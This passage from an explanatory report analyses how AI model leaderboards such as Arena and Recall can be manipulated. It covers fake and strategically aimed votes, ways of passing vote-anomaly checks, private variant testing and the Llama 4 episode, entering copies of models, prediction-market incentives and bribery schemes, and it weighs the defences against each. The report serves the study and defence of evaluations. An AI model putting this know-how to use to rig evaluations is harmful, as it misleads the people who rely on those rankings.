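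These gains are probably overestimates. The added votes were copies of existing ones, and a language needed only 20 battles in the data to qualify. A model can look excellent in 20 battles by luck, and copying those battles thousands of times repeats the lucky results. New requests from real users would produce more ordinary results. The researchers' analysis fits this explanation, because models tended to gain more when their best language had fewer battles. The attack should still raise the rank of a model that really is better in one language, but perhaps by fewer than 15 places.

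The manipulation can also skew later evaluations. If a developer or researcher reuses an arena's requests as a fixed benchmark, the benchmark will contain too many requests of the kind that favoured A.

### What defences cost

Huang, Nasr and colleagues told Arena about their attack in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences. Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. It also discarded votes if an answer contained a model's name, which defeats an attacker who asks the models who they are. The team was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to separate people from bots.

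The researchers treat these measures as ways to raise the price of an attack:

total cost = (number of accounts × cost per account) + (number of battles × cost per battle) + cost of recognising the target

Logins raise the cost of each account, and vote limits increase the number of accounts an attacker needs. If each account could enter 50 battles a day, 30 accounts would need a month to enter the 45,000 battles required to move a model from second to first. By then a newer model might have taken the lead. Finishing sooner would take more accounts, so the price of fake accounts matters a great deal.

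Both measures also affect honest users. Some people will leave if they have to log in, and others may ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous. The researchers suggest that a platform could cap votes at the median user's activity, but that would restrict the busier half. Arena still invites people in its FAQ to submit as many prompts and votes as they like, so any limit is presumably well above normal use.

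Arena could also reject requests that someone has used before. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that an attacker would then have to spend about $2.20 to train a program for each new request. At that price, 45,000 battles would cost about $99,000. But Min and colleagues built a program that also worked on requests it wasn't trained on, which would save an attacker most of that money. The rule would also discard honest votes on common questions.

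Another defence compares each person's votes with those of ordinary users and flags anyone whose voting pattern is very unlikely among them. In the version that Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested, about 1% of honest voters would fail the check by chance, or about 1,000 in 100,000, and people with unusual tastes would be flagged more often. Attackers can also pass the check by voting in line with the public ranking whenever their target is absent. To counter this, the researchers propose publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who copies them stands out. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the published ranking less accurate.

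Min and colleagues found similar gaps in two defenses. Suspending users who repeated the same choice too often removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack, but not from attacks with more varied votes. A check on voting records worked until the attackers cast about a fifth of their votes normally. It then caught only 20% of the attackers, and they kept more than 85% of their gain.

Min and colleagues tried discarding surprising votes, but even with their strictest filter, the more advanced attacks still raised their target by six or seven places, down from nine or ten. The filter would also distort a ranking based on honest votes. If users are expected to prefer A to B 75% of the time, the filter deletes every vote for B, and A wins 100% of the remaining votes. It would also discard the first unexpected wins of an agent that had just improved.

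None of these checks would stop strategic prompting, because the voters are voting honestly. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar requests and giving each group equal weight. In the Hungarian example, suppose the Hungarian requests form one of 20 groups and A wins 45% of the votes in each of the other 19. A's overall share would be about 47%, however many Hungarian requests its supporters added.

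Equal weight gives small groups too much influence. If the Hungarian group had only its original 100 votes, adding 100 false votes for B would cut A's share in that group from 80% to 40% and its overall share by two percentage points. Without grouping, the same votes would cut A's overall share by less than half a point. A better rule would give each group a fixed weight based on how often trusted users make such requests. The platform would still have to decide which users to trust and update the weights as people's needs changed.

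Fleisig and colleagues also suggest stopping people from viewing many comparisons without voting, since attackers skip comparisons while they look for their target. But honest users also skip comparisons when they can't decide, and a platform that discouraged this would get more random votes.

### Manipulating a ranking of agents

No published experiment has tried these attacks on Arena's agent ranking, but its design makes some of them easier and others harder. An attacker can probably recognize a model more easily than in chat, because a long session gives far more evidence than one answer. It shows how the model plans, writes code, responds to corrections and recovers from errors. However, Arena runs all the models in the same harness, so an attacker can't use differences between harnesses as clues.

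Each verdict may also count for more than a chat vote. If one in five of the roughly 36,600 agent sessions per model ended with a click to approve or disapprove, a typical model would have about 7,300 verdicts, compared with around 43,000 votes for a typical model in the text ranking. If 70% of those verdicts were approvals, about 250 false approvals would raise the approval rate to 71%. With 49 models and even assignment, an attacker would have to start about 12,000 sessions to get the target model 250 times. Each session would take longer than a chat vote, though the attacker could abandon it after recognising that the model wasn't the target.

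Approval is only one of the four signals in the headline score. A dishonest user could also praise the agent and accept all its corrections, but clicks and praise don't affect Bash Reliability. False verdicts also count for less over time, because recent sessions have more weight.

Voting on other systems is less useful to a manipulator in the agent ranking, which doesn't use Bradley-Terry scores. A false complaint about model B lowers B and raises all the other models by the same small amount, so it can move A past B but can't change the order of A and C.

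Strategic prompting should carry over with little change. Random assignment doesn't prevent it, because users still determine the mix of jobs. If A's supporters submit thousands of jobs that A does unusually well, all the models will receive them and A will rise in the rankings, even if the supporters judge every result honestly.

### Betting on the ranking

People outside the AI industry can also have a reason to rig a ranking. Polymarket and Kalshi, two prediction markets, let people bet on which company or model will lead Arena's text leaderboard on a given date. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) reports that Polymarket's monthly market had a trading volume of $36.3 million in December 2025 and $4.2 million in October 2026. These totals include every trade, so they overstate what any one person could win.

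Castle gives the example of an attacker who raises the chance of winning a bet from 20% to 70%. Suppose each contract pays $1 if it wins and the attacker buys 50,000 of them at 20 cents, for $10,000. The expected payout rises from $10,000 to $35,000, so the attack is profitable if the votes cost less than $25,000. But buying that many contracts would push up the price. Kalshi's volume for all of October was only about $97,000, so a large bet would be hard to place there.

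How far an attacker must move the rankings also depends on what the bet is on. Both markets use the version of the table without style correction. On 24 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, Argon and Neon held the top three places in it, with 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523 points. Kalshi sells separate contracts on individual models, so an attacker who had bet on Argon would need to close an 11-point gap. Polymarket's contracts are on companies, so an attacker who had bet on a rival to Google would have to lift that company's model above all three.

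The false votes only have to stay on the leaderboard until the market checks it. For the December contracts, Kalshi will check at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on 31 December and Polymarket at noon. Under the rules in Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, changes to the leaderboard after a contract expires do not count, so the attacker would still be paid even if Arena removed the votes the next day. Some contracts recur more often, such as the weekly one that Robinhood's *Best AI this week* offered in August 2026, with Claude at 98 cents and each rival at one cent.

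Something similar may have happened in music. In June 2026 a song by Malcolm Todd briefly topped Spotify's daily US chart, and Kalshi paid out on a bet that had looked very unlikely to win. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth. Castle notes no public proof that the person behind the streams had placed a bet.

No case of vote manipulation on Arena is well documented. In early 2025 Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard, though a platform would not detect a successful attack that looked like ordinary voting. An anonymous trader claimed in an online forum to have voted on Arena with a script and profited from bets on its ranking, and other users put the winnings at $10,000 to $15,000. Arena replied that it may have filtered out the votes without the trader noticing, in which case the trader won the bets by luck.

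Castle recommends that prediction markets limit the size of such bets and delay payment while a platform investigates suspicious activity. Markets could also settle bets using a model's average position over a month. An attacker would then have to keep the false votes in place for weeks, which would cost more and give Arena longer to find them.

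## Manipulation by developers, and the organiser's own interests

Developers can raise their rank even when every voter is honest, because they decide which systems to enter and how many, and on some platforms they also decide which scores the public sees. The organiser also makes choices that affect the ranking, and may earn its income from the companies it ranks.

### Publishing only the best score

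Suppose a developer privately tests 27 equally good variants of a model on an arena and publishes only the one that scores highest. Votes are noisy, so some variants score above their true level by luck. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is about two standard errors too high.

For a model that wins about half its votes, the standard error on Arena's scale is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. The expected inflation in points is then:

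| Votes per variant | Best of 3 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 17 | 22 |
| 4,000 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 16,000 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The top two models in Arena's text table were 7 points apart in late November 2026, so an 11-point error could decide first place. The winner's score is somewhat inflated even if nobody tests in private, because whichever model comes first has probably been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds that on a fixed benchmark, halving the winner's expected inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

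The inflation shrinks as new votes come in. If the chosen variant has 1,000 test votes that overrate it by 22 points, another 9,000 votes after its release reduce the error to about 2 points. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that luck in private testing gives no advantage if the public score uses only fresh votes.

New votes don't remove the whole gain, because real variants differ. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant gets 1,000 test votes. The best of 27 would then score about 46 points above the average variant. About 11 of those points would be luck, and the other 35 would be a real difference. The 35 points would remain after any number of new votes, because users do prefer that variant. But the developer has chosen it for its success with Arena's voters, who may like longer or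 friendlier answers that are no more correct.

### Private testing on Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated how much of this happened at Arena. They combined several data sources covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 to find models being tested privately. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena and had complained that one of its models appeared in too few battles.

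"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private models from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google over the three months of the count. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images. The paper found no private models from academic labs, and concluded that only some developers knew they could test many variants at once.

The researchers' simulation of the resulting advantage is hard to interpret. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and in another about 50 points from testing twenty. The simulated variants also differed in true ability, so the gain comes from both luck and choosing a better model.

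They also ran a more informative experiment on the live site, entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is unsurprising, but a developer could have published the higher score and withdrawn the lower one. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That difference is just outside the margin of error, so at least some of it is probably real.

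### The Llama 4 episode

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its Maverick model ranked second on Arena's leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026), a blog post that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, explains that the ranked model was not the one developers could use. Meta described it in its materials as an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality". Researchers who compared the two found that the Arena version gave longer, more polished answers with more emojis.

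Users were already confused because Maverick didn't seem better than models that ranked below it, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. The version that Meta had released came 32nd when Arena added it. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the first version was customised to suit human preferences, and said it would update its own policies.

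Luck can't plausibly explain a difference of thirty places. Meta had entered a model that was better at winning votes, and more votes would only have confirmed its high rank. The ranking misled people because they took it as a guide to a different model. An arena can prevent this by ranking only versions that the public can use, and by checking later that the developer hasn't changed them.

The same problem could arise with agents and would be harder to notice. A developer could enter an agent with a larger budget for each job, or with a harness that makes it check its work three times, then sell a cheaper version under the same name.

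### Unequal data and silent removals

Private testing also gives a developer data, because each variant receives users' requests. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data from Arena's battles and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. A single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for a model from the small company Reka.

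Access to the requests was also unequal. A developer that ran its model on its own servers saw every request the model received. If another company hosted the model, the developer could ask Arena for only 20% of the data from that model's battles.

Last month's requests are useful for training because many of them are repeated. Of the requests Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of Arena data in their training sets. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 requests in Arena-Hard, with an AI judge choosing the better answer.

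| Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers describe the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. If human voters had responded in the same way, the rise would equal about 200 points on Arena's scale. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not improve, so the researchers conclude that the benefit was specific to Arena. But a short round of training seldom adds much knowledge, so the model's answers could have become more useful even though its MMLU score didn't rise. Testing the model on open-ended requests from a different group of users would have been a better check.

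Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had stopped or almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. It had removed 87.8% of open-weight models, 89% of fully open-source ones and 80% of proprietary ones. The difference in removal rates between open and closed models is fairly small, and some removals are unavoidable when votes are spread across hundreds of models.

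Removals can still distort the scores when users' requests change. In one simulation, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% of the time on another. If D is removed before the second kind becomes common, B keeps its early wins and avoids the later losses. Removing D halfway through the simulation changed the order of the remaining models.

### Arena's reply

Arena defended its private testing as a service open to developers in general. It told 404 Media that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release "like we have helped many other model providers in the past". It also said it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, so developers can't simply report their highest score from testing. The programmer Simon Willison objected on his blog that a developer could still test dozens of models, release the one with the best score, and leave the other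 scores unpublished.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* explained that the site shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because this improves the site for users. The largest companies often have several of the best models. The policy is reasonable for a free service that has to attract visitors, but it gives companies that are already ahead more data they can use to stay ahead.

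Arena also rejected the claim that training on its data produces such large gains on its leaderboard. The experiment leaves this open because an AI judge chose the winners, and it may have rewarded a style that people care about less. The result still makes some benefit likely, since the requests in Arena-Hard came from Arena's users and its rankings agree fairly well with those users' rankings.

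Arena changed some of its policies before the dispute became public. Singh and colleagues believe their questions helped prompt a December 2024 post in which Arena committed to showing models at consistent rates, although they still saw large differences in those rates afterwards. Private testing has continued, and Hays and colleagues described it in March 2026 as something Arena already provides.

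The two sides still disagree about whether choosing among private variants is a fault. Helping a developer find its best model is a legitimate use of a test, and any gain that came from luck fades with new votes. But readers can't judge a score properly without knowing how many attempts it took. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing the results of all private tests and limiting each developer to a fixed number of variants at a time, such as three. Publishing every result might discourage developers from testing unfinished models. Arena could avoid much of this effect by publishing only the number of variants behind each release and starting the public score from scratch.

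### Entering copies of one's own model

A developer can also benefit from luck by publicly entering the same model several times under different names. Suppose ten developers have equally good models and one of them enters five copies. That developer now has five of the 14 entries, and so a 36% chance of first place instead of 10%. Near-copies, such as versions saved at slightly different points in training, work equally well.

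Hays and colleagues separate two effects of adding a copy of a model. The copy gives the developer another chance to win, because it gets its own random set of votes. It is also a new competitor, which slightly changes every other model's score. They prove that with enough models and votes, the first effect outweighs the second for any developer with a real but uncertain chance of winning. This holds even if all voters have the same tastes, so the problem is separate from the one in the bakery example, where adding a third website reversed the order of the other two.

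A simulation measured the gain in rank by taking Arena's scores on 1 January 2026 as the models' true abilities and generating new votes with up to five extra copies of each model. Some models rose seven or more places with a single extra copy. The largest gains came on specialised leaderboards such as coding, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average. Gains on the main text leaderboard were much smaller. The top models also gained little, since a model already in second place can rise only one place.

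Hays and colleagues propose a defence called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer ranks its own models, and the platform doesn't let a model score higher than any model its developer placed above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and places X above Y. If the votes give X 1,495 points and Y 1,510, the platform cuts Y to 1,495. If X gets the higher score, nothing changes. The developer's best score is therefore X's score, and entering Y doesn't raise it.

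In the simulations, the method removed almost all the benefit of copies, though a few models could still gain about two places. It also made the overall ranking more accurate, because developers usually know which of their own models is better. This gain in accuracy disappeared only when the developers' rankings contained a good deal of error.

However, the defence assumes that developers enter their models at the same time. On a live leaderboard, a developer could enter one copy, wait for its score, and then place a new copy above it, repeating this until a copy scored well by luck. A platform could reduce this problem by limiting how often developers enter models, or by not letting a new entry go above an old one until the new entry has many votes.

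### Entering copies of other models

A developer can also benefit from entering copies of a different model. In the bakery contest, agent B overtook agent A only because agent C entered, so B's developer would have had a reason to enter C. A developer who wants to overtake a rival looks for a model that usually loses to the developer's own system but does well against the rival. Each copy gives the developer's system more easy wins and the rival more hard matches.

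Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic nomination and tested it on the same votes as their other attacks. For each model, they found which other model helped it most, then added as many as ten copies of that model and its battles. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to fourth. Most gains were between one and seven places.

When they also skewed the requests towards each model's strengths, the largest gain rose to 45 places in a table of 55 models, but only nine models moved up more than ten places.

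These attacks need more data than the number of copies suggests. The average model in this set took part in about 3,600 battles, so ten copies of it would add about 36,000, compared with the 10,000 false votes allowed in the researchers' voting attacks. The copied battles also repeat any chance results in the originals. An organiser should notice ten identical entries, so this crude version is easy to block, but it would be harder to stop a developer from building several different weak models of suitable strengths.

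Fleisig and colleagues also looked for effects of this kind among models already on the leaderboard. Including or excluding one family of models, such as Claude, could move an unrelated model by up to four places. Deleting the same number of battles at random could account for some of these changes, but not all. This shows that ordinary releases can have a similar effect, and doesn't suggest that anyone entered those models to manipulate the rankings.

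### Harmonic weighting

Fleisig and colleagues' proposed defence reduces the influence of weak models. It first ranks the models by their head-to-head results, then gives each win a weight that depends on the winner's rank r:

weight = (1 − β) + β / r

With β at 0, every win counts equally, as in ordinary Bradley-Terry. The researchers found the best compromise at 0.75, where a win by the top model has a weight of 1, a win by the second has 0.625, and a win by the tenth has 0.325. If a developer adds many copies of a low-ranked model, the copies' wins against a rival then lower the rival's score less.

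The method has a precedent in elections. The Pacific island of Nauru uses a Borda count in which a candidate gets 1 point for a first choice, 1/2 for a second and 1/3 for a third. Fleisig and colleagues cite research that found strategic nomination less effective there than in Kiribati, which used the ordinary Borda count for some elections.

With harmonic weighting, the largest gain from manipulation on the Arena data fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. The weighting therefore limits extreme cases without making manipulation less useful to a typical developer. It also changes the ranking even when nobody manipulates it, because an unexpected win by a low-ranked model counts for less.

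### Several gamblers in one trading contest

Trading contests reward a similar strategy when first place pays far more than the other places. Suppose ten agents compete for 1,000 tokens, and the organiser pays developers on the schedule Recall uses for backers, which gives half the pool to first place. Eight agents trade cautiously and finish within 5% of their starting balance. One developer enters the other two and has them bet everything in opposite directions on the same coin. If the coin moves more than 5% either way, one of them finishes first and the other last.

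| What the developer enters | Average prize |
|---|---|
| One cautious agent, no better than its rivals | about 100 tokens |
| One agent that bets on a rise | about 250 tokens |
| Two agents that bet in opposite directions | about 500 tokens |

Before fees, the pair makes no profit from trading because one agent gains what the other loses, but it still collects half the pool with a fifth of the entries.

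The tactic also works when the bets are independent rather than exact opposites. Suppose a developer enters three unskilled agents with independent returns, each twice as volatile as any of their seven unskilled rivals. One of the three will finish first about 57% of the time, compared with 30% if they were only as volatile as the rivals.

The developer can also profit as a backer, without knowing which way the coin will move. If people have spread their boost evenly over the ten agents in the first example, the pair has a fifth of the boost, but its backers will receive half the backers' prizes. A small amount of extra boost on the pair therefore earns about two and a half times the average reward.

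Recall's scoring rule for contests with real funds makes reckless bets less attractive. The organiser could also combine each developer's agents into one portfolio before ranking, so that opposite bets cancel out. Making developers name their main agent in advance, as in You-Rank-We-Rank, would help less. It would remove the benefit of the second entry and cut the average prize from 500 tokens to about 250, but a single agent that gambles would still earn more than a cautious one. To remove that advantage too, the organiser would have to reduce the gaps between prizes or lengthen the contest. Any rule about what one developer may enter also requires the organiser to know which agents belong to the same person.

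### Leaderboard competition as a game

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, ask whether competition between developers would reach a stable outcome with a correct ranking. In their mathematical model, every AI system has a true quality that the organiser can't see. Developers are rewarded only for rank, and they can raise their scores by training for the specific test, which costs money but doesn't make the system more useful in general.

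The first result is that if the developers reach an equilibrium, the better systems rank higher and no developer trains for the test.

No equilibrium exists if any developer can overtake the system just above it for less than the higher rank is worth. Suppose A is slightly better than B, and moving from second place to first is worth $1 million. If B can pass A by spending $100,000 on training for the test, B will do so. A then spends a little to regain the lead, and B responds again. Eventually one of them decides that first place isn't worth the cost and stops spending. The other can then cut its spending too, which makes overtaking cheap again.

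The incentive to manipulate the ranking therefore depends on how much the reward changes from one rank to the next. If only first place earns a reward, the incentive is strongest for developers near the top. If the top ten all earn the same reward, it is strongest for those around tenth place. Smaller differences in reward between ranks would weaken the incentive, but an organiser can't control how much publicity or investment a developer gets from being first.

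Chen and colleagues suggest that the organiser train every system on the same material from the test before scoring it, an existing method called tune-before-test. Further training then adds little, so a model needs much more of it to overtake another. They tried this with five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. With no common training, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the order of two models. After 3,000 steps of common training, changing the order would have taken at least 384,668 extra steps.

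That second number is very uncertain because it comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the 3,000 steps that the researchers ran. The models also differed greatly in size, whereas the leading systems on a real leaderboard are often nearly equal. The method would also be hard to use on an arena, because the organiser would need permission to train each company's private model, and training every model on past votes would teach them all to please voters.

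Competition for votes may also make systems more alike. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) cites work by Donahue and Raghavan showing that ranking by ordinary win rate can push developers towards similar products, while other weightings can encourage them to specialise. Every agent a bakery owner tries could then build much the same website, even though no developer had cheated.

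### Who pays the organiser

Arena's largest conflict of interest comes from its customers. In September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay by usage rather than by subscription, so a large developer that disliked its rank could quickly take its business elsewhere.

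Arena's valuation has grown with its sales. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) covers the January funding round, when annualised revenue was about $30 million. In October Arena raised another $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led that round, and both had also backed companies that Arena ranks. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a 2025 funding round for Anthropic.

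Arena has a strong reason to resist pressure from customers, because its evaluations would be worth little if buyers thought companies could pay for a better rank. In October it said publicly that the world needs a neutral third party to test how AI behaves in real use, and that it was taking on that role. No published evidence shows that Arena has changed a score for a customer.

However, an organiser can favour its customers without changing any scores. Arena decides how often each model appears, when to remove one, how many private variants to test, whether to correct for style, and which signals count in the agent index. It can give a good reason for each decision and still tend to choose the options its largest customers like. Such a bias would be hard to detect, perhaps even for Arena's own staff.

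Arena points to its open-source software and the millions of conversations it has released. Outsiders can use these to check how it calculates scores from a given set of votes, but not whether that set is complete or why some models appeared more often than others. Since February 2026, Arena has offered funding for independent research on evaluation. This may produce useful criticism, but researchers who depend on the money may hesitate to publish their harshest findings. An outside auditor with access to all the votes, private tests and sampling rates would be a stronger safeguard.

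A token platform has a different conflict of interest. People need RECALL to boost agents, so interest in the contests raises demand for the token. Recall's founders and early investors gain when the price rises, whether or not the rankings are accurate. Short contests with frequent surprises may attract more stakers than long ones that measure skill better. The platform also has a reason to advertise its rankings as ungameable and little reason to publish how often backers do worse than chance. On Bittensor, the owner of a subnet designs how its miners compete and receives a share of its new tokens, so the owner also profits when the contest is popular.

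Fixed benchmarks have some of the same conflicts of interest. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified and reported its own models' scores on it, and Cognition, which sells a coding agent, writes and runs FrontierCode. Developers can also run a benchmark many times in private and publish the best result without outsiders knowing how many runs there were. But if the benchmark is public, anyone sceptical of a score can check it by running the released agent on the same tasks. Arenas and private benchmarks don't allow this, so their users have to trust the organiser much more.

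## Collusion, bribery and fake identities

Arena and Recall both treat each voter or staker as a separate source of information. Collusion is an agreement among voters to support an agent whatever they think of its work. Friends may promise to back one another's agents, or a developer may pay strangers for votes. One person can achieve the same result alone by using many accounts, which researchers call Sybil identities.

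### Collusion and shared taste

Suppose ten accounts choose agent A's bakery website every time it appears. They might belong to friends of A's developer, or to bakers who like plain pages with large type, which A happens to build. The records look the same in both cases, with ten accounts agreeing far more often than chance would predict, even though only the bakers' votes are honest evidence about what bakers want.

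An experiment could tell bakers who prefer plain sites from friends who have agreed to support agent A. If the platform showed these accounts a plain site by agent B beside an ornate one by A, the bakers should choose B, while friends who recognised A's work should still choose A. The friends could pass as bakers only by voting against A. However, most accounts probably vote too rarely for this to work.

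Other evidence comes from outside the votes, such as payments between users or many accounts sharing one IP address. The platform can see some of this, but outsiders usually can't.

### One vote per account, or one per token

If every account has one vote, a person with 100 accounts has 100 votes. Weighting votes by stake removes this advantage, because 100 tokens carry the same weight in one account as they do split across 100 accounts. But someone with 10,000 tokens then has as much influence as 100 people with 100 tokens each.

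Steemit, a blogging site that pays authors and voters in tokens, weights votes by stake. *A Puff of Steem* (Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues, 2018) proves that if voters' stakes are unequal, the post that people like most overall can miss first place even when everyone votes honestly. The proof uses a worst case in which the richest voters prefer a different post, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

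Square-root weights are a common compromise. A holder of 10,000 tokens gets a weight of 100 and a holder of 100 tokens gets 10, so the richer one has ten times the influence instead of a hundred times. But the richer holder can divide a stake of s tokens equally among k accounts:

total weight = k × √(s/k) = √k × √s

Splitting the tokens across four accounts doubles the holder's influence, and splitting them across 100 accounts raises it from 100 to 1,000. That is as much as 100 separate people with 100 tokens each would have, so the compromise no longer limits the holder's influence.

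If votes are weighted by the square of the tokens each account holds, voters gain influence by pooling their tokens. Two people with 100 tokens each have a combined weight of 20,000 if they vote separately, but 40,000 if they put their tokens in one account.

Only a linear rule avoids both problems. Let f(s) be the weight of an account with s tokens. If neither splitting nor pooling changes the total weight, then:

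f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b)

Building up a stake one token at a time gives f(s) = s × f(1), so weight must be proportional to tokens.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, proved a more general result about sharing a reward among the computers that run a blockchain. Even when each participant's share can depend on what everyone else contributes, the proportional rule is the only one that treats participants alike, pays out the whole reward, never charges anyone and gives no advantage to splitting or pooling. The result assumes that participants care only about their average reward. If they dislike risk and a lottery gives the whole reward to one of them, they gain by pooling and sharing the winnings.

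A linear rule doesn't prevent collusion. Two holders who agree to support the same agent still give it their combined weight, though they gain nothing extra by merging their accounts.

### The price of bought support on Recall

Under Recall's linear rule, each staked token gives one unit of boost, so a developer who wants an agent to look popular has to own a lot of tokens or pay people who do.

A holder with a share s of all boost could divide it in the same proportions as everyone else and receive the same share of the prize pool, R. Putting all of it on a hopeless agent earns nothing. The price of the false support is therefore:

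cost per contest = s × R + cost of holding the stake

If the pool is 1,000 RECALL and the holder has 10% of all boost, the holder gives up about 100 tokens per contest. If the stake is 1,000 tokens and could have earned 1% a month elsewhere, holding it costs another 10 tokens a month, though it provides boost for every contest in that month. The holder also risks a fall in the token's price.

Supporting a mediocre agent is cheaper. If the agent always comes fourth and the other backers have forecast this correctly, the holder recovers about 40 tokens from the agent's prize, which lowers the net cost to about 60 tokens.

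Making a hopeless agent look like the favourite costs more. In the earlier trading contest, the agent with the most boost should have received about 31% of the total. If everyone else forecast correctly, a buyer would need about 24% of all boost to give the hopeless agent as much as that one, and would give up about 240 tokens per contest. That is roughly $5 at the token's 2026 price of about 2.2 cents, or about $5,300 if the prize pool were a thousand times larger. Because the buyer gets the stake back, false support is expensive mainly when the prize pool is large.

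A developer with no tokens could instead pay other backers to support their agent. Someone with 1% of all boost gives up only about 10 tokens by backing a hopeless agent, so ten such people might agree for a little over 100 tokens in total. Recall designed its system to publish backers' stakes on the blockchain, which would help the developer check that they had backed the agent as agreed.

The purchase doesn't change the agent's performance score, though it may still improve the agent's position by raising its certainty score.

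Bribes can also cost far less than the harm they do. Newman explains in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* that when many small participants control a blockchain, each one's choice barely changes an attack's chance of success, and most of the damage falls on other people. The same reasoning applies to token holders who vote. Suppose a rigged ranking would reduce the value of a platform's tokens by $1 million. A sole owner would refuse any bribe below that amount. If 1,000 people own equal shares, each would lose $1,000. If each person's vote changes the chance of rigging by only one percentage point, a bribe of just over $10 would cover their expected loss. Bribing a majority would then cost little more than $5,000.

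### The P+epsilon attack

A platform that pays people for voting with the majority is open to a bribe that may cost the briber nothing. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes this bribe and credits the idea to Andrew Miller. P is the normal payment for agreeing with the majority, and epsilon is a small extra amount.

Suppose evaluators compare two essays and earn 10 tokens each if they vote with the majority. Nearly all of them prefer essay A. The developer of the agent that wrote essay B promises 11 tokens to everyone who votes for B, but only if A wins. An evaluator then earns:

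| Evaluator's vote | If most others vote for A | If most others vote for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 tokens | 0 tokens |
| B | 11 tokens, from the developer | 10 tokens, from the platform |

Voting for B pays more whatever the others do, so evaluators who care only about tokens will all vote for B, even if they expect A to win. B then wins, and the developer owes nothing.

The developer has to make evaluators believe the promise. With 1,000 evaluators, the developer would owe the most, 5,489 tokens, if 499 voted for B and A won. The developer could lock that amount in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays automatically when certain conditions hold, and recover it if B won. Soóki-Tóth et al. (2025) study blockchains on which such contracts make bribery cheap and let the two sides deal without trusting each other.

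*Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) distinguishes bribes that reward people for following instructions from bribes that pay only if the attack succeeds. The P+epsilon bribe pays only if the attack fails, so the briber pays nothing if it succeeds.

One defence is to make evaluators pay a deposit, which those in the minority lose when the vote is close. With a deposit of 100 tokens, the bribe would have to exceed 110, and the developer would need to lock up about 55,000 tokens instead of 5,500. But honest evaluators with unusual taste could also lose their deposits.

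Evaluators could also try to cheat the briber. If 51% voted for A and 49% for B, A would win and the 49% would collect the bribe. But each A voter would earn more by switching to B, and if enough of them did, B would win and nobody would collect the bribe.

Rival bribes make the outcome harder to predict. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* points out that if A's developer makes the same kind of offer, evaluators earn most by voting for the essay they expect to lose. But if too many of them do this, that essay wins.

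The P+epsilon attack assumes that voters care only about money and believe the attacker's promise. Buterin notes that Bitcoin has a similar weakness in theory and has survived, perhaps because enough of the people who run it are honest. Arena doesn't pay for agreement, so only ordinary bribes would work there. Bittensor does reward agreement with the consensus, which makes it a more natural target, but nobody seems to have documented such an attack on it.

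### How Steem's rewards encouraged vote-selling

The best evidence on what people do when votes earn tokens comes from Steem, the blockchain behind Steemit. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (Li and Palanisamy, 2019) analysed the activity of 1.12 million accounts between March 2016 and August 2018. By the end of that period, Steem was creating about 53,800 STEEM a day for posts and dividing them according to the stake-weighted votes each post received in its first week. A post's author got 75% of its reward, and its voters shared the rest.

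A voter's part of that remaining 25% was:

share = (√(b + v) − √b) / √T × min(t/30, 1)

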